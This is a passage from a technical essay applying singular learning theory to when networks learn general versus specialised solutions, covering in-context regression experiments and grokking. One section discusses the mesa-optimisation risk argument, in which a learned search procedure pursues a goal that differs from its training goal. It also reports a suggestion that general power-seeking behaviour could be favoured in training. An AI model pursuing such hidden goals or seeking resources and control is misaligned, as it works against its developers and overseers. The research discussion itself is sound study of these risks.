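A general mechanism that is slightly wrong everywhere can later lose its lead. Suppose it leaves an error of 0.01 nats on every case in the example with equal frequencies. The full collection of 1,000 circuits leaves no error but has λ = 5,000. The ratio $R$ is $4{,}800/0.01 = 480{,}000$, so the collection overtakes the general mechanism at about 7.6 million samples, or 3.8 million with the correction for rare types. The same trade-off appears in *in-context regression*, in which a network infers a task from examples in its input. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that a memorising predictor can displace a general one late in training, but takes much longer to do so when there are many tasks.

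If the general mechanism fails on only a few types, keeping it and adding circuits for the exceptions gives a lower free energy than replacing it with specialised circuits for every type. In the digit-addition example, the misprint raised the adding rule's loss by about 7.5 nats on one question in 60. Above about 215 samples, the posterior would favour adding a circuit with λ = 5 to store the misprint over keeping the rule alone.

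If the general mechanism and the full collection both fit perfectly, the one with the lower λ wins, to leading order. A collection for $K$ types has λ = $5K$, so the general mechanism wins if there are more than 40 types. With fewer, the collection wins however much data there is. Modular addition is an example, since a network can either memorise it or compute it.

The threshold of 40 types applies only in the limit of extremely large samples. Because each circuit sees only its own share of the data, a collection of $K$ equally common types has a penalty of about $5K\log(n/K)$, compared with $200\log n$ for the general mechanism. These penalties are equal at about 75 types for 10,000 samples and about 57 types for a million. The number of types therefore mostly determines which solution is favoured, but the constants can favour a moderate collection even at very large sample sizes, up to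 about 300 million samples for 50 types.

### The argument that varied environments favour learned search

An informal argument about AI risk has the same structure. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a mesa-optimiser, meaning a network that searches through possible actions or plans, instead of a stock of heuristics. They worry about such a network because the goal that guides its search could differ from the goal its developers trained it on. They argue that varied environments make learned search more likely.

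They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose an environment has $N$ different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits in total and spends $f(x)$ of them on building a search procedure that can contribute $x$ bits on whatever instance it meets. Training divides its remaining bits among the $N$ instances, so each instance receives

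$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As $N$ grows, each instance gets a smaller share of the bits that training puts into heuristics, while the search procedure still contributes its full $x$ bits to each instance. Building the procedure takes $f(x)$ bits, so it raises the total when $N$ is greater than $f(x)/x$. For example, a search that contributes 10 bits per instance and takes 2,000 bits to build raises the total when there are more than 200 instances. The training budget $P$ matters only because it must be at least $f(x)$.

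This closely resembles the comparison between a general mechanism and a collection of specialised circuits when both fit perfectly. Each comparison sets a fixed penalty against a penalty per case, and the ratio of the two determines how many cases are enough. In the invented example, that ratio was 200/5 = 40.

The two accounts treat frequency differently. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training maximises the minimum performance over all instances, so a rare instance counts as much as a common one. Their model would give the same answer for both examples with 1,000 types. The Bayesian calculation weights each type by its frequency, and the general mechanism needs 13 times as much data in the example where one type dominates as in the other. An environment with many types of case can therefore still favour a shortcut for a long time if most of those types are rare.

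Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes questionable simplifications. They assume that the resources needed to build a search procedure do not depend on $N$, and they note that $N$ is vague, since we can divide an environment into instances at several levels of detail. The assumption that each instance needs a completely distinct policy favours search, because it prevents heuristics from sharing parts. Suppose the 1,000 circuits shared a part with λ = 100 and each added only 0.5 to the total. The general mechanism would then need more than 200 types, rather than 40, to have the lower λ.

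They also argue from compression. A stored route through a long maze has to specify every turn, but a path-finding algorithm stays the same length however long the maze is. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a search algorithm that can solve any maze, even though the training data contained only one. Each turn acts as a separate case that adds to λ. At 0.5 per turn, a stored route with 1,000 turns would have a total λ of 500, which is more than a search procedure with λ = 200.

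However, a short description does not guarantee a low λ. In Lau and colleagues' contrived model, a random lookup table had a lower λ than the identity function, and the architecture matters in ordinary networks too. A network whose layers all have separate weights needs a new copy of the search step for every step it takes. If each copy adds 10 to λ, a 20-step search adds 200. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, might need only one copy. Hubinger and colleagues also expect recurrent networks to be more likely to learn search, though their reason is that such networks can do more computation. They suggest that a penalty on running time would discourage learned search, but λ includes no such penalty.

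*Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the argument more strongly, claiming that encoding policies directly "would require exponentially more parameters" as environments become more varied. If the parameters for each circuit simply add up, the total grows only in proportion to the number of types of case. It grows exponentially if the number of types does. For example, each independent yes-or-no feature doubles the number of types, so ten features give 1,024.

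### How costly is a search procedure?

The most serious objection to applying this to learned search is that nobody knows $\lambda_g$ for a search procedure in a real network. If $\lambda_g$ were 20,000 instead of 200, 1,000 circuits with a total λ of 5,000 would be simpler and equally accurate, so the general mechanism would never have the lower free energy. The argument from diversity would still hold for a large enough number of types, but we could conclude little from it about any particular environment.

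No one appears to have published a measurement of λ for a learned search procedure. Researchers would first need a network that they knew to be searching, and Hubinger and colleagues note that this is hard to establish without a precise general definition of an optimiser or better tools for interpreting networks. An upper bound may be easier to get. If someone built a small ReLU network that performed the search with $d$ weights, Watanabe's bound would imply that λ, the coefficient of $\log n$, is at most $d/2$ in a larger network that contained it. To show that search has the smaller λ, we would also need a lower bound on λ for the competing heuristics.

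The closest measurement comes from Elliott and colleagues, who trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an empty grid of 11 by 11 cells. In a fraction α of the episodes, the cheese was equally likely to be in any cell. In the rest, it was in the top-left corner. They estimated λ for 25 agents trained with α = 0.6, as each agent passed through three policies:

| Policy | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
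|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Head for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Go to the cheese wherever it is | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Here the policy that works everywhere has an estimated λ 2.6 times that of the better shortcut and nearly 12 times that of the crude one. This supports the assumption that a general mechanism can add a substantial fixed amount to λ. But the grid has no obstacles, so an agent only has to compare two positions, not search for a path. The estimates for the general policy also vary widely between agents, and they drifted down late in training while behaviour barely changed, so one policy can evidently have implementations with different λ.

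The fraction α determines how often the shortcut fails. When the cheese can be anywhere, the policy of heading for the corner misses it from about 71% of starting arrangements, so with α = 0.6 it fails in about 42% of all episodes. Elliott and colleagues derive the same crossing condition as for ordinary loss, but replace the loss with regret, which is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible. The corner policy has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, so its total regret is proportional to α. Halving α therefore doubles $R$ and slightly more than doubles the number of episodes that the general policy needs. Levine lists the corresponding question for gradient descent as an open problem, even for a one-dimensional version of the coin game and a network with two hidden units.

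Elliott and colleagues also suggest that the general behaviour may be the undesirable one. An agent trained in many environments could learn a tailored policy for each, or it could learn to acquire resources and control wherever it is, which helps in many environments. The second behaviour might be much simpler to represent than many tailored policies, so the posterior could give it more weight even though it earns less reward. They have not tested this. In the invented example, a general mechanism that lost 0.01 nats on every case kept more posterior weight than the more accurate collection for millions of samples.

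## When the general solution is simpler but fits less well

In the cheese experiment, the policy that worked everywhere had the higher λ and the better fit, so more data favoured it. In the invented example, by contrast, the general mechanism was simpler but left a small error on every case, so more data eventually favoured the specialised circuits. The best-studied real case is in-context linear regression, where transformers make a similar switch from a general solution to a specialised one during training.

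### Two ways to infer a linear rule

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It learns in context when it works out a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) defined each task by a list of eight numbers, $t$. An input $x$ is a list of eight random numbers, and its output is $y = t\cdot x$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. Each sequence has 16 input-output pairs from one task, and the network predicts each output from its input and the pairs before it.

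Before training, the researchers drew $M$ tasks from a standard Gaussian distribution, where $M$ is the task diversity. Each training sequence was newly generated from one of these tasks, chosen at random, so tasks repeated during training.

The general solution is ridge regression. From the inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$ so far, it estimates the task as

$$\hat t = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

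This is the average of the posterior over tasks for a learner that knows only that tasks come from a Gaussian distribution. It works as well on new tasks as on the training tasks.

The specialised solution is the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE. It stores the $M$ training tasks and averages them, giving task $t_m$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2\right).$$

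No predictor has a lower squared error than dMMSE on the training distribution. dMMSE does badly on a new task because its estimate is always a mixture of the training tasks.

Suppose there are 100 training tasks. Roughly one wrong task in ten fits a single example about as well as the right one, so after three examples dMMSE has usually identified the task. Ridge has to determine eight numbers, and each example determines about one of them. After three examples its average squared error is still about 5, down from 8 at the start.

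If both predictors output full probability distributions, we can measure the difference between them in nats. dMMSE starts with probability $1/M$ on the right task, so its log loss over a whole sequence is at most $\log M$ nats higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start. Ridge's is about 18 nats higher in this set-up. dMMSE's loss is therefore about $18 - \log M$ nats lower than ridge's per sequence, which is 13 nats for 128 tasks and nearly 8 for 32,768. Over the same range, the table dMMSE stores grows from about 1,000 numbers to about 262,000.

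Carroll and colleagues expected this to produce three regimes. With few tasks, dMMSE should have lower loss and lower λ, so it should be favored at every sample size. With an intermediate number, dMMSE should fit better but have higher λ, so ridge should be favored first and dMMSE later. With very many tasks, ridge should remain favored throughout any practical training run.

### What the transformers learned

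The transformers had two layers and 2.65 million parameters, and trained for 150,000 steps with 1,024 new sequences at each step. The number of training tasks, $M$, ranged from 1 to $2^{15}$ across networks, and one further network received a new task in every sequence. The main test used tasks from outside the training set, where ridge does well and dMMSE does not.

Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended between the two, and their loss was still falling slowly. This change in the final solution is the task diversity threshold, which Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023.

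For $M$ between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks first fell towards ridge's level and then rose to dMMSE's. This is transient generalisation, in which the network learns a general solution and later loses it.

| Training tasks | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | 2,570 | 3,180 | 9,200 | 14,700 | 29,700 | 34,400 |
| Solution at the end of training | dMMSE | dMMSE | dMMSE | dMMSE | between | ridge |

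The network trained on 16 tasks began to move away from the ridge solution after about 2.6 million sequences, and the one trained on 128 tasks did so after about 15 million. Networks trained on four tasks or fewer went directly to dMMSE. The main experiment used a single random seed, but three smaller architectures behaved similarly.

Carroll and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the outputs of all the networks throughout training. The analysis didn't use the formulas for either predictor, but its second direction matched the difference between ridge and dMMSE. Networks with intermediate $M$ moved towards ridge along this direction before turning towards dMMSE. Even random motion can produce turning points in this kind of analysis, so the rise in loss on new tasks is firmer evidence.

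A network can make similar predictions to ridge or dMMSE while having a different distribution over tasks, because different distributions can have the same average. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered the distribution implied by a trained transformer's predictions. They had the transformer generate a long continuation of a sequence, fitted a regression to the result, and repeated this many times. The spread of the fitted tasks gives the implied distribution. As $M$ grew, this distribution moved from dMMSE's towards ridge's. During training with 32 tasks, it first approached ridge's distribution and then moved towards dMMSE's.

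With eight tasks, the recovered distribution closely matched dMMSE's on sequences from the training tasks, but it matched neither predictor's on sequences from new tasks. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network really differs from both predictors on new tasks or their method fails there. The claim that the network implements dMMSE therefore applies only to its behaviour on the training tasks.

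### The λ measurements

λ depends on the architecture, so we cannot calculate it from the formulas for ridge and dMMSE. Carroll and colleagues applied the sampling estimator to the finished networks instead. Those with large $M$ gave a value for ridge, and those with small $M$ gave values for dMMSE.

As the three regimes require, the dMMSE estimate rose with $M$ and crossed the ridge estimate at about the task diversity where transient generalisation begins.

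Above $M = 32$, however, the dMMSE estimate stopped rising even though the networks had more tasks to store. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may only partly approximate dMMSE.

The sampler settings are another possible cause. They set the estimator's multiplier, $n\beta$, to 30, the value that the usual $n/\log n$ would give for only 150 samples, so the estimate describes the valley at a coarse tolerance. With 32 tasks, each task counts for about one sequence. Forgetting every task raises the loss by a limited amount, however many tasks there are, so the estimate could level off even if λ kept growing.

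Other problems also limit what these estimates show:

- The sampler had not fully settled for some of the finished low-$M$ networks, which are the ones that supply the dMMSE values.
- No network above the threshold ended at dMMSE, so there is no λ for dMMSE where it matters most for explaining the threshold.
- The measurements come from the end of training, but the networks left ridge much earlier. When Carroll and colleagues tracked the estimate during training, it jumped at about the right time for some intermediate values of $M$. For larger ones the jump was weak or absent, possibly because a late fall in the estimate, common to all the networks, hid it.

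The measurements therefore support the predicted order of the two λ values where transience begins, but the measured difference between the values is too unreliable to predict when a network will switch.

### An account based on description length

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, predicts when the switch happens. It covers linear regression and two other settings. In one of these, each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The general solution counts the balls drawn so far, while the specialised one compares them with the urns from training. In the other, the network receives labelled items and must label a noisy copy of one of them. It can copy the label from its input or recall it from training.

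The researchers trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. They modelled each network's output as a weighted average of the general and specialised predictions. The log-odds of the specialised predictor against the general one are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^\beta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is the extra loss of the general predictor. $K$ is now a description length in bits, and $\Delta K^\beta$ is shorthand for $\log 2$ times the difference between the two predictors' values of $K^\beta$.

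The complexity term comes from a prior that gives a predictor a probability proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, each extra bit would halve the prior probability. $K$, the length of the predictor's shortest description, is uncomputable, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing each predictor's program, and any data it needs, with four standard compressors and taking the smallest file size. The specialised predictor's file includes the table of tasks, so it grows with $M$.

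The first term is the accumulated evidence. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain $\Delta L$ nats from every sample, but neural networks make less progress per step as training continues. If the remaining loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, adding up the progress over $N$ steps gives an effective sample size proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, quadrupling the number of steps only doubles the evidence.

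Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three free parameters, α, β and γ, to 80% of the combinations of $M$ and $N$ in each experimental condition and held out the rest. Across 72 conditions, with 11 training runs each, the predictions had a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The predicted weight on the specialised solution had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the network's relative closeness to that solution.

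All three parameters were necessary. Without α, the formula predicted memorisation far too early, and without β it penalised complexity too heavily. The formula applies only after an initial period, once the network's behaviour resembles a mixture of the two predictors.

Compressed file size is an imperfect measure of a predictor's complexity. In three classification conditions, the files for the two predictors were almost the same size when there were few tasks, yet the networks clearly favoured memorising. The researchers got a good fit only after multiplying the size of the general predictor's code by five. Copying a label from the input is evidently harder for a transformer to learn than you would expect from the length of the program.

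### When the switch comes

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the switching time:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Adding tasks raises the numerator because the table gets longer, and lowers the denominator because the specialised predictor's advantage shrinks. The exponent is greater than 1, so it amplifies both effects. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and doubling the number of tasks raises the complexity term by 50% and cuts the loss gap by 10%. The ratio then rises by a factor of 1.67, and the switching time by a factor of 2.8.

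If the complexity term grows as $M^\beta$ and the loss gap stays fixed, $N^*$ grows as $M^{\beta/(1-\alpha)}$, which is faster than linear only when $\alpha + \beta > 1$.

In the urn setting, the measured switching time did grow faster than linearly, although the last two switches departed from the prediction as memorisation slowed. In the regression networks of Carroll and colleagues, the step with the lowest loss on new tasks rose less than sixfold as the number of tasks rose eightfold, from 16 to 128. This does not conflict with the urn result, because that step marks the start of the departure from ridge, whereas $N^*$ marks the halfway point.

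Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks with wider hidden layers memorised sooner. The fitted β fell exponentially with width, which reduces the complexity term and lowers $N^*$. For a description of 10,000 bits, lowering β from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts $K^\beta$ from 251 to 100. The fit doesn't explain why width has this effect. The compressed program is the same size for every network, so anything that makes a table easier to store in a wider network has to be represented by a lower β. λ could in principle explain the effect, because it depends on the architecture, but nobody has derived how it changes with width for these two solutions.

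### A fixed penalty or a growing one

Both accounts predict that a simpler general solution comes first and a better-fitting specialised one later. In Watanabe's formula the complexity penalty is $\Delta\lambda\log n$, which grows with the amount of data, while in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues it is fixed before training starts.

Each number that the data determine adds ½ to λ, because it must be specified more precisely as $n$ grows. But a compressed file stores each number at a fixed precision, so its size doesn't depend on $n$.

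The derivation by Wurgaft and colleagues assigns prior probability to the weights that implement a predictor exactly. When weights are continuous, these weights usually have probability zero. The fixed penalty makes more sense as a measure of the prior volume of weights within a fixed tolerance of the predictor, whereas Watanabe's tolerance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

Existing data hardly distinguish the two. Between 100,000 and 10 million samples, $\log n$ rises by only 40%, and small changes in α or β could compensate for that. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula by removing each fitted parameter, which does not test a penalty that grows as $\log N$.

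Both accounts also use training steps in place of samples, but this substitution cannot be literal. With 128 tasks, dMMSE fits each sequence about 13 nats better than ridge. If storing 1,024 numbers raises λ by 512, the critical sample size is only a few hundred sequences. λ cannot exceed half the parameter count, or 1.3 million here, and even a difference in λ that large would give a critical sample size of about 1.4 million sequences, ignoring constants. The network began to move away from ridge only after about 15 million sequences.

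Carroll and colleagues' networks predict single values rather than distributions, but with the true noise variance this increases the saving and worsens the mismatch. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the log-odds formula only for qualitative predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues remove the mismatch by fitting α and γ, which convert steps into a smaller effective number of samples.

### Whether every network eventually switches

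For any finite $M$, dMMSE has a lower loss on the training distribution than ridge, so the free energy formula implies that dMMSE eventually wins if the network can represent it. Yet the networks trained on 362 or more tasks were still at ridge when training ended.

Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors but approached the specialised one faster. Raventós and colleagues missed this because they measured only the distance to ridge.

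The urn experiments provide stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues trained one network on 256 urns for 2 million steps (20 times the usual length) and another on 512 urns for 10 million (100 times), lowering the learning rate over time. Both networks eventually switched to the specialised solution. At least in this setting, some networks that appear to have settled on the general solution just need more training to switch.

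But some runs levelled off before they reached the specialised solution. Lowering the learning rate helped in some conditions, but the effect was fragile. In one regression setting, it helped when the learning rate rose for the first 500 steps before falling, but not when it rose for the first 5,000. A network that is getting relatively closer to dMMSE may therefore never reach it.

Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons why their networks stayed at ridge, without settling on one:

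- **Limited capacity.** The network may be unable to represent dMMSE well enough to beat ridge. A table of 256 tasks has only 2,048 numbers, which is small beside 2.65 million parameters, but the network also has to compute the weights for averaging them. Smaller architectures did have slightly lower thresholds.
- **Too little training.** Near the threshold, the loss on new tasks reached its minimum at about step 30,000, so the networks had another 120,000 steps in which to move away.
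- **Loss of flexibility.** λ estimates fell in all the networks at roughly the stage when those near the threshold would have had to switch. In a similar but smaller transformer, many internal weights had collapsed towards zero during such a fall, which could make later changes difficult.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports evidence for a capacity limit in a related setting. The tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The general solution counts which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The specialised solution identifies the chain and recalls its table of probabilities.

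All the networks began by predicting from the overall frequencies of the symbols. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then went straight to memorising, but with more, they learned the general solution first and memorised later. This general phase lasted longer as the number of chains increased. In the best-fitting curve, its length grew roughly as $1/(7000 - k)^2$ for $k$ chains, so it would be about 25 times as long at 6,300 chains as at 3,500, and infinite at about 7,000. In a separate measurement, the fraction of chains that the networks memorised extrapolated to zero at about 5,000 chains.

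Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that a network with more chains than this stays general forever. No finite training run can confirm that, so the upper threshold is an extrapolation from networks that did switch. To find what causes the threshold, they studied a simplified version of the memorising circuit. The threshold depended strongly on the part that turns a recognised task into predictions, and removing one hidden layer from that part lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

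A capacity limit is compatible with Bayesian selection. If no setting of the weights can memorise well enough to fit better than the general solution, $\Delta L$ is not positive, and the general solution has lower free energy under the formula at every sample size. The same limit would make the formula for $N^*$ invalid, because $\Delta L$ in that formula is calculated from the ideal predictors, whether or not the network can implement them.

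### Learning speed and shared circuits

The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, is harder to explain by free energy. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of one part of the general circuit and changed nothing else, the threshold roughly doubled. Slowing the learning doesn't change the loss or λ of any solution, so the posterior stays the same, but it does change which solution the network reaches first.

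They explain the threshold as a race between the general circuit and memorisation. When two circuits contribute to the same prediction, training gives more weight to the one that is currently more accurate. That circuit then receives more of the gradient, so a small early lead can decide the outcome. Adding chains slows memorisation but barely changes how long the general circuit takes to form. Close to the threshold, networks that differed only in their random seed either formed the general circuit quickly or never formed it.

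In a second test, Gibson and colleagues supplied the identity of the chain directly to a late layer, and the threshold rose by a factor of ten. This is weaker evidence for a race, because supplying the identity both speeds up memorising and makes the memorising solution simpler, so we would expect the rise under either account.

Above the lower threshold, the general solution comes first because it is learned faster, and memorising replaces it later because memorising has a lower training loss. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had described this later replacement in similar Markov chain experiments, where an algorithm with a better fit, and perhaps greater complexity, slowly took over. But if speed alone can put the general solution first, this order is not evidence that the general solution has the lower λ.

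An effect of task diversity can also arise from the training equations alone, without a Bayesian posterior. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyses gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, in a simplified model. The training loss falls steadily whatever the task diversity. The test loss rises when there are 10 tasks, as it would under memorisation, but falls steadily when there are 100.

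Another explanation is that circuits compete for space inside the network. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) tested this by widening the embeddings, the vectors that carry information between layers. In-context performance then peaked higher and declined more slowly, as we would expect if the circuits had been competing for space.

This seems to conflict with the finding that wider hidden layers make memorisation happen earlier, but embedding width and hidden-layer width may have different effects. Both circuits use the embeddings, so wider embeddings may let them coexist, while wider hidden layers may mainly help the network store tasks. The tasks also differed, and nobody appears to have varied both widths in the same experiment.

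The two solutions can even help each other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that finally replaces in-context learning is a hybrid that relies partly on the weights and partly on the context, and that it shares circuits with the in-context strategy. In their set-up, in-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own, and appeared only because the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. Comparing the free energies of the two finished solutions would not reveal this, because it leaves out how the network builds them.

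## When both solutions fit the training data

In the regression networks, the solution that stored the training tasks always fitted them better than ridge did, but in other problems a specialised and a general solution can both answer every training question correctly. If their training losses are exactly equal, the terms proportional to $n$ cancel in the difference between their free energies, and for large $n$ the solution with the lower λ has the lower free energy.

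This comparison treats the training questions as the whole distribution, as in the addition network that only received the 60 questions in its table.

### Grokking on modular addition

In the standard example, modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has to give the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. With $p = 53$ there are 53², or 2,809, possible questions, and the network trains on a fixed fraction of them. It soon gets all the training questions right but stays near chance on the rest. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the rest rises abruptly. Power and colleagues reported this effect in 2022 and called it grokking.

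The network first memorises answers and later computes them. Researchers who took trained networks apart found that the later rule uses Fourier components, and Levine describes it as a "clock" algorithm. For a frequency $k$, the network places each number on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network can do with products:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

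Each candidate answer $c$ gets a score of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. With $p = 53$ and $k = 1$, the correct answer scores 1 but the nearest wrong answers score 0.993, so the network adds scores from several frequencies $k$. With all 26 frequencies, the correct answer would score 26 and every other answer would score −0.5.

In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) followed this change in a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. In the subtraction task, the vectors that represent the numbers formed a disordered cloud at step 1,000. By step 10,000 they lay on a ring, and most of their variation was in a few frequencies. After 100,000 steps, the researchers could bypass the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 with almost no loss of accuracy. They also rounded the weights to four levels and estimated how short a program could generate them,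 and this estimate fell sharply as the network began to generalise. The later solution is therefore simpler by several measures, but none of these is a measurement of λ.

### What each stored example adds

The $n$ in Watanabe's formula is the number of observations, including repeats of the same question. The number of distinct training questions, $D$, also matters, because a memorising solution has to store an answer for each one.

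Suppose each stored answer adds $\lambda_s$ to the λ of the memorising solution, while the rule has a fixed coefficient $\lambda_g$. The two are equal when

$$D = \frac{\lambda_g}{\lambda_s}.$$

Above this number of questions, the rule has the lower λ. This is the same threshold as in the invented example with specialised circuits, except that each training question now counts as a type of case.

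The comparison assumes that every question occurs many times among the $n$ observations. If each occurs only once, the logarithmic formula is a poor approximation for the memorising solution, but we can still calculate the free energy as a running total of prediction losses. A network that only memorises has no information about the answer to a new question. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 53 answers, each new question adds log 53, or 3.97 nats, to its free energy.

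The rule has to be learned only once. If learning it takes 2,000 nats, the rule has the lower free energy from about 500 questions onward. If it takes more than about 11,150 nats, the rule has the higher free energy even with all 2,809 questions.

### The critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues made a similar argument without using λ in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They call a circuit efficient if it can produce large logits, the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities, with small weights. They measure weight size by the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

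A network that answers every training question correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. That requires larger logits and therefore larger weights, but weight decay penalizes the squared norm of the weights. When two circuits both give the right answers, training can lower the total penalty by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

When a question is added to the training set, the network needs extra norm to fit it unless the circuit already answers it correctly. A memorising circuit should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the efficiency of the rule stays the same. Varma and colleagues expect memorising to be more efficient for a handful of examples. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two are equally efficient. The strength of the weight decay should not affect this size, because it depends only on how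 the two efficiencies compare.

This explains which circuit training ends with, but the delay in grokking also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which training adjusted the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all questions and one correct only on the training set. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, its strength started to grow substantially around step 2,500, and it then displaced the other table. Its strength never grew when it was less efficient, and there was no delay when both tables were equally fast to learn.

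The argument led them to predict two effects that nobody had reported, and they then found both in trained networks:

- **Ungrokking.** They took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a dataset well below the critical size. It went back to memorising, and its test accuracy collapsed.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network improved late in training but only partially. In one example it reached a test accuracy of 83%.

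Ungrokking ends like transient generalisation, with the loss of a general solution, but here the researchers caused it by shrinking the training set.

In the free energy formula, the parameter norm belongs to the constant term, as it does in the polygon network. Two solutions with very different norms can have the same λ. The experiments by Varma and colleagues therefore support the existence of a critical dataset size, but not the claim that λ determines it.

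*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows that grokking does not require weight decay. In the paper's setup, a model predicts a label of +1 or −1 from one weak but perfectly informative feature and $d$ noise features unrelated to the label. If there are more noise features than training samples, the model can fit the training labels from noise alone. If the informative feature is also weak enough, the model stays at chance on new data.

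With fewer noise features than samples, the model cannot fit the labels exactly using noise alone. The remaining error slowly drives it to learn the informative feature. In one experiment with 400 samples and 360 noise features, the model grokked without weight decay, but a weight decay of 0.001 prevented grokking.

The number of noise features acts as a critical dataset size here. With more samples than that, the general solution wins because it fits better. With 360 noise features and 400 samples, for example, memorising leaves about a tenth of the squared error, even though training accuracy can already be perfect. Two solutions can therefore have equal training accuracy but different losses.

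The data can also determine whether training can reach a memorising or general solution at all. According to *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), some training distributions leave a hidden neuron with only memorising optima, and others lead it to general ones. For distributions in between, both kinds of optima can coexist. This gives an explanation of ungrokking and semi-grokking that does not depend on comparing norms.

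### Calculating λ for the two solutions

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, used λ itself. They trained networks with one hidden layer of $K$ neurons on modular addition, with squared error as the loss. The output is

$$f(a,b) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} v_j\,\big(s_j(a)+t_j(b)\big)^2.$$

Each neuron looks up one number for $a$ and one for $b$, adds them, squares the result, and multiplies it by a list $v_j$ of $p$ output weights. It therefore has $3p$ weights.

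Early in training, the lookup values barely change, and the network fits the answers by adjusting its output weights. Cullen and colleagues model this memorising stage as a network whose lookup values are frozen at random. Later, the lookup values also change, and the network learns useful features. For that stage, they assume all the neurons are in use and have no special relationship to one another. Each neuron then has one free direction, because doubling its lookup values and dividing its output weights by four leaves its contribution unchanged. The neuron's other $3p-1$ directions each add ½ to λ.

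| Solution | λ | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lookup values frozen | between $\frac{1}{2}p(2p-1)$ and $\frac{1}{2}pK$ | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
| Feature learning, all neurons in use | $\frac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$ | 80,896 |

The upper end of the memorising range applies at this width because the 1,024 random features are linearly independent across the 2,809 questions, so the data determine all 54,272 output weights.

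Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with higher λ to a general one with lower λ. These figures give the opposite order, but the two formulas describe different models. The memorising formula leaves out the 108,544 lookup values, which the loss would also constrain if they were free to change. Also, 1,024 frozen features cannot in general fit a training set of about 1,120 questions (40% of the total) exactly, so the memorising solution in the formula would not have the same loss as the general one.

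The feature-learning figure is also too high for this task. The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, and there are 53 outputs for each of 2,809 questions, or 148,877 numbers in total. If the loss near an exact fit is a sum of squares in the directions that change those outputs, λ is at most half that total, or about 74,400.

Cullen and colleagues note that the general solution may effectively use fewer neurons, in which case the smaller number replaces $K$. Its λ would then be below 27,136 if it used at most 343 neurons. This assumes that unused neurons add nothing to λ, although a spare hidden unit raised λ in the linear models of Drton and Plummer.

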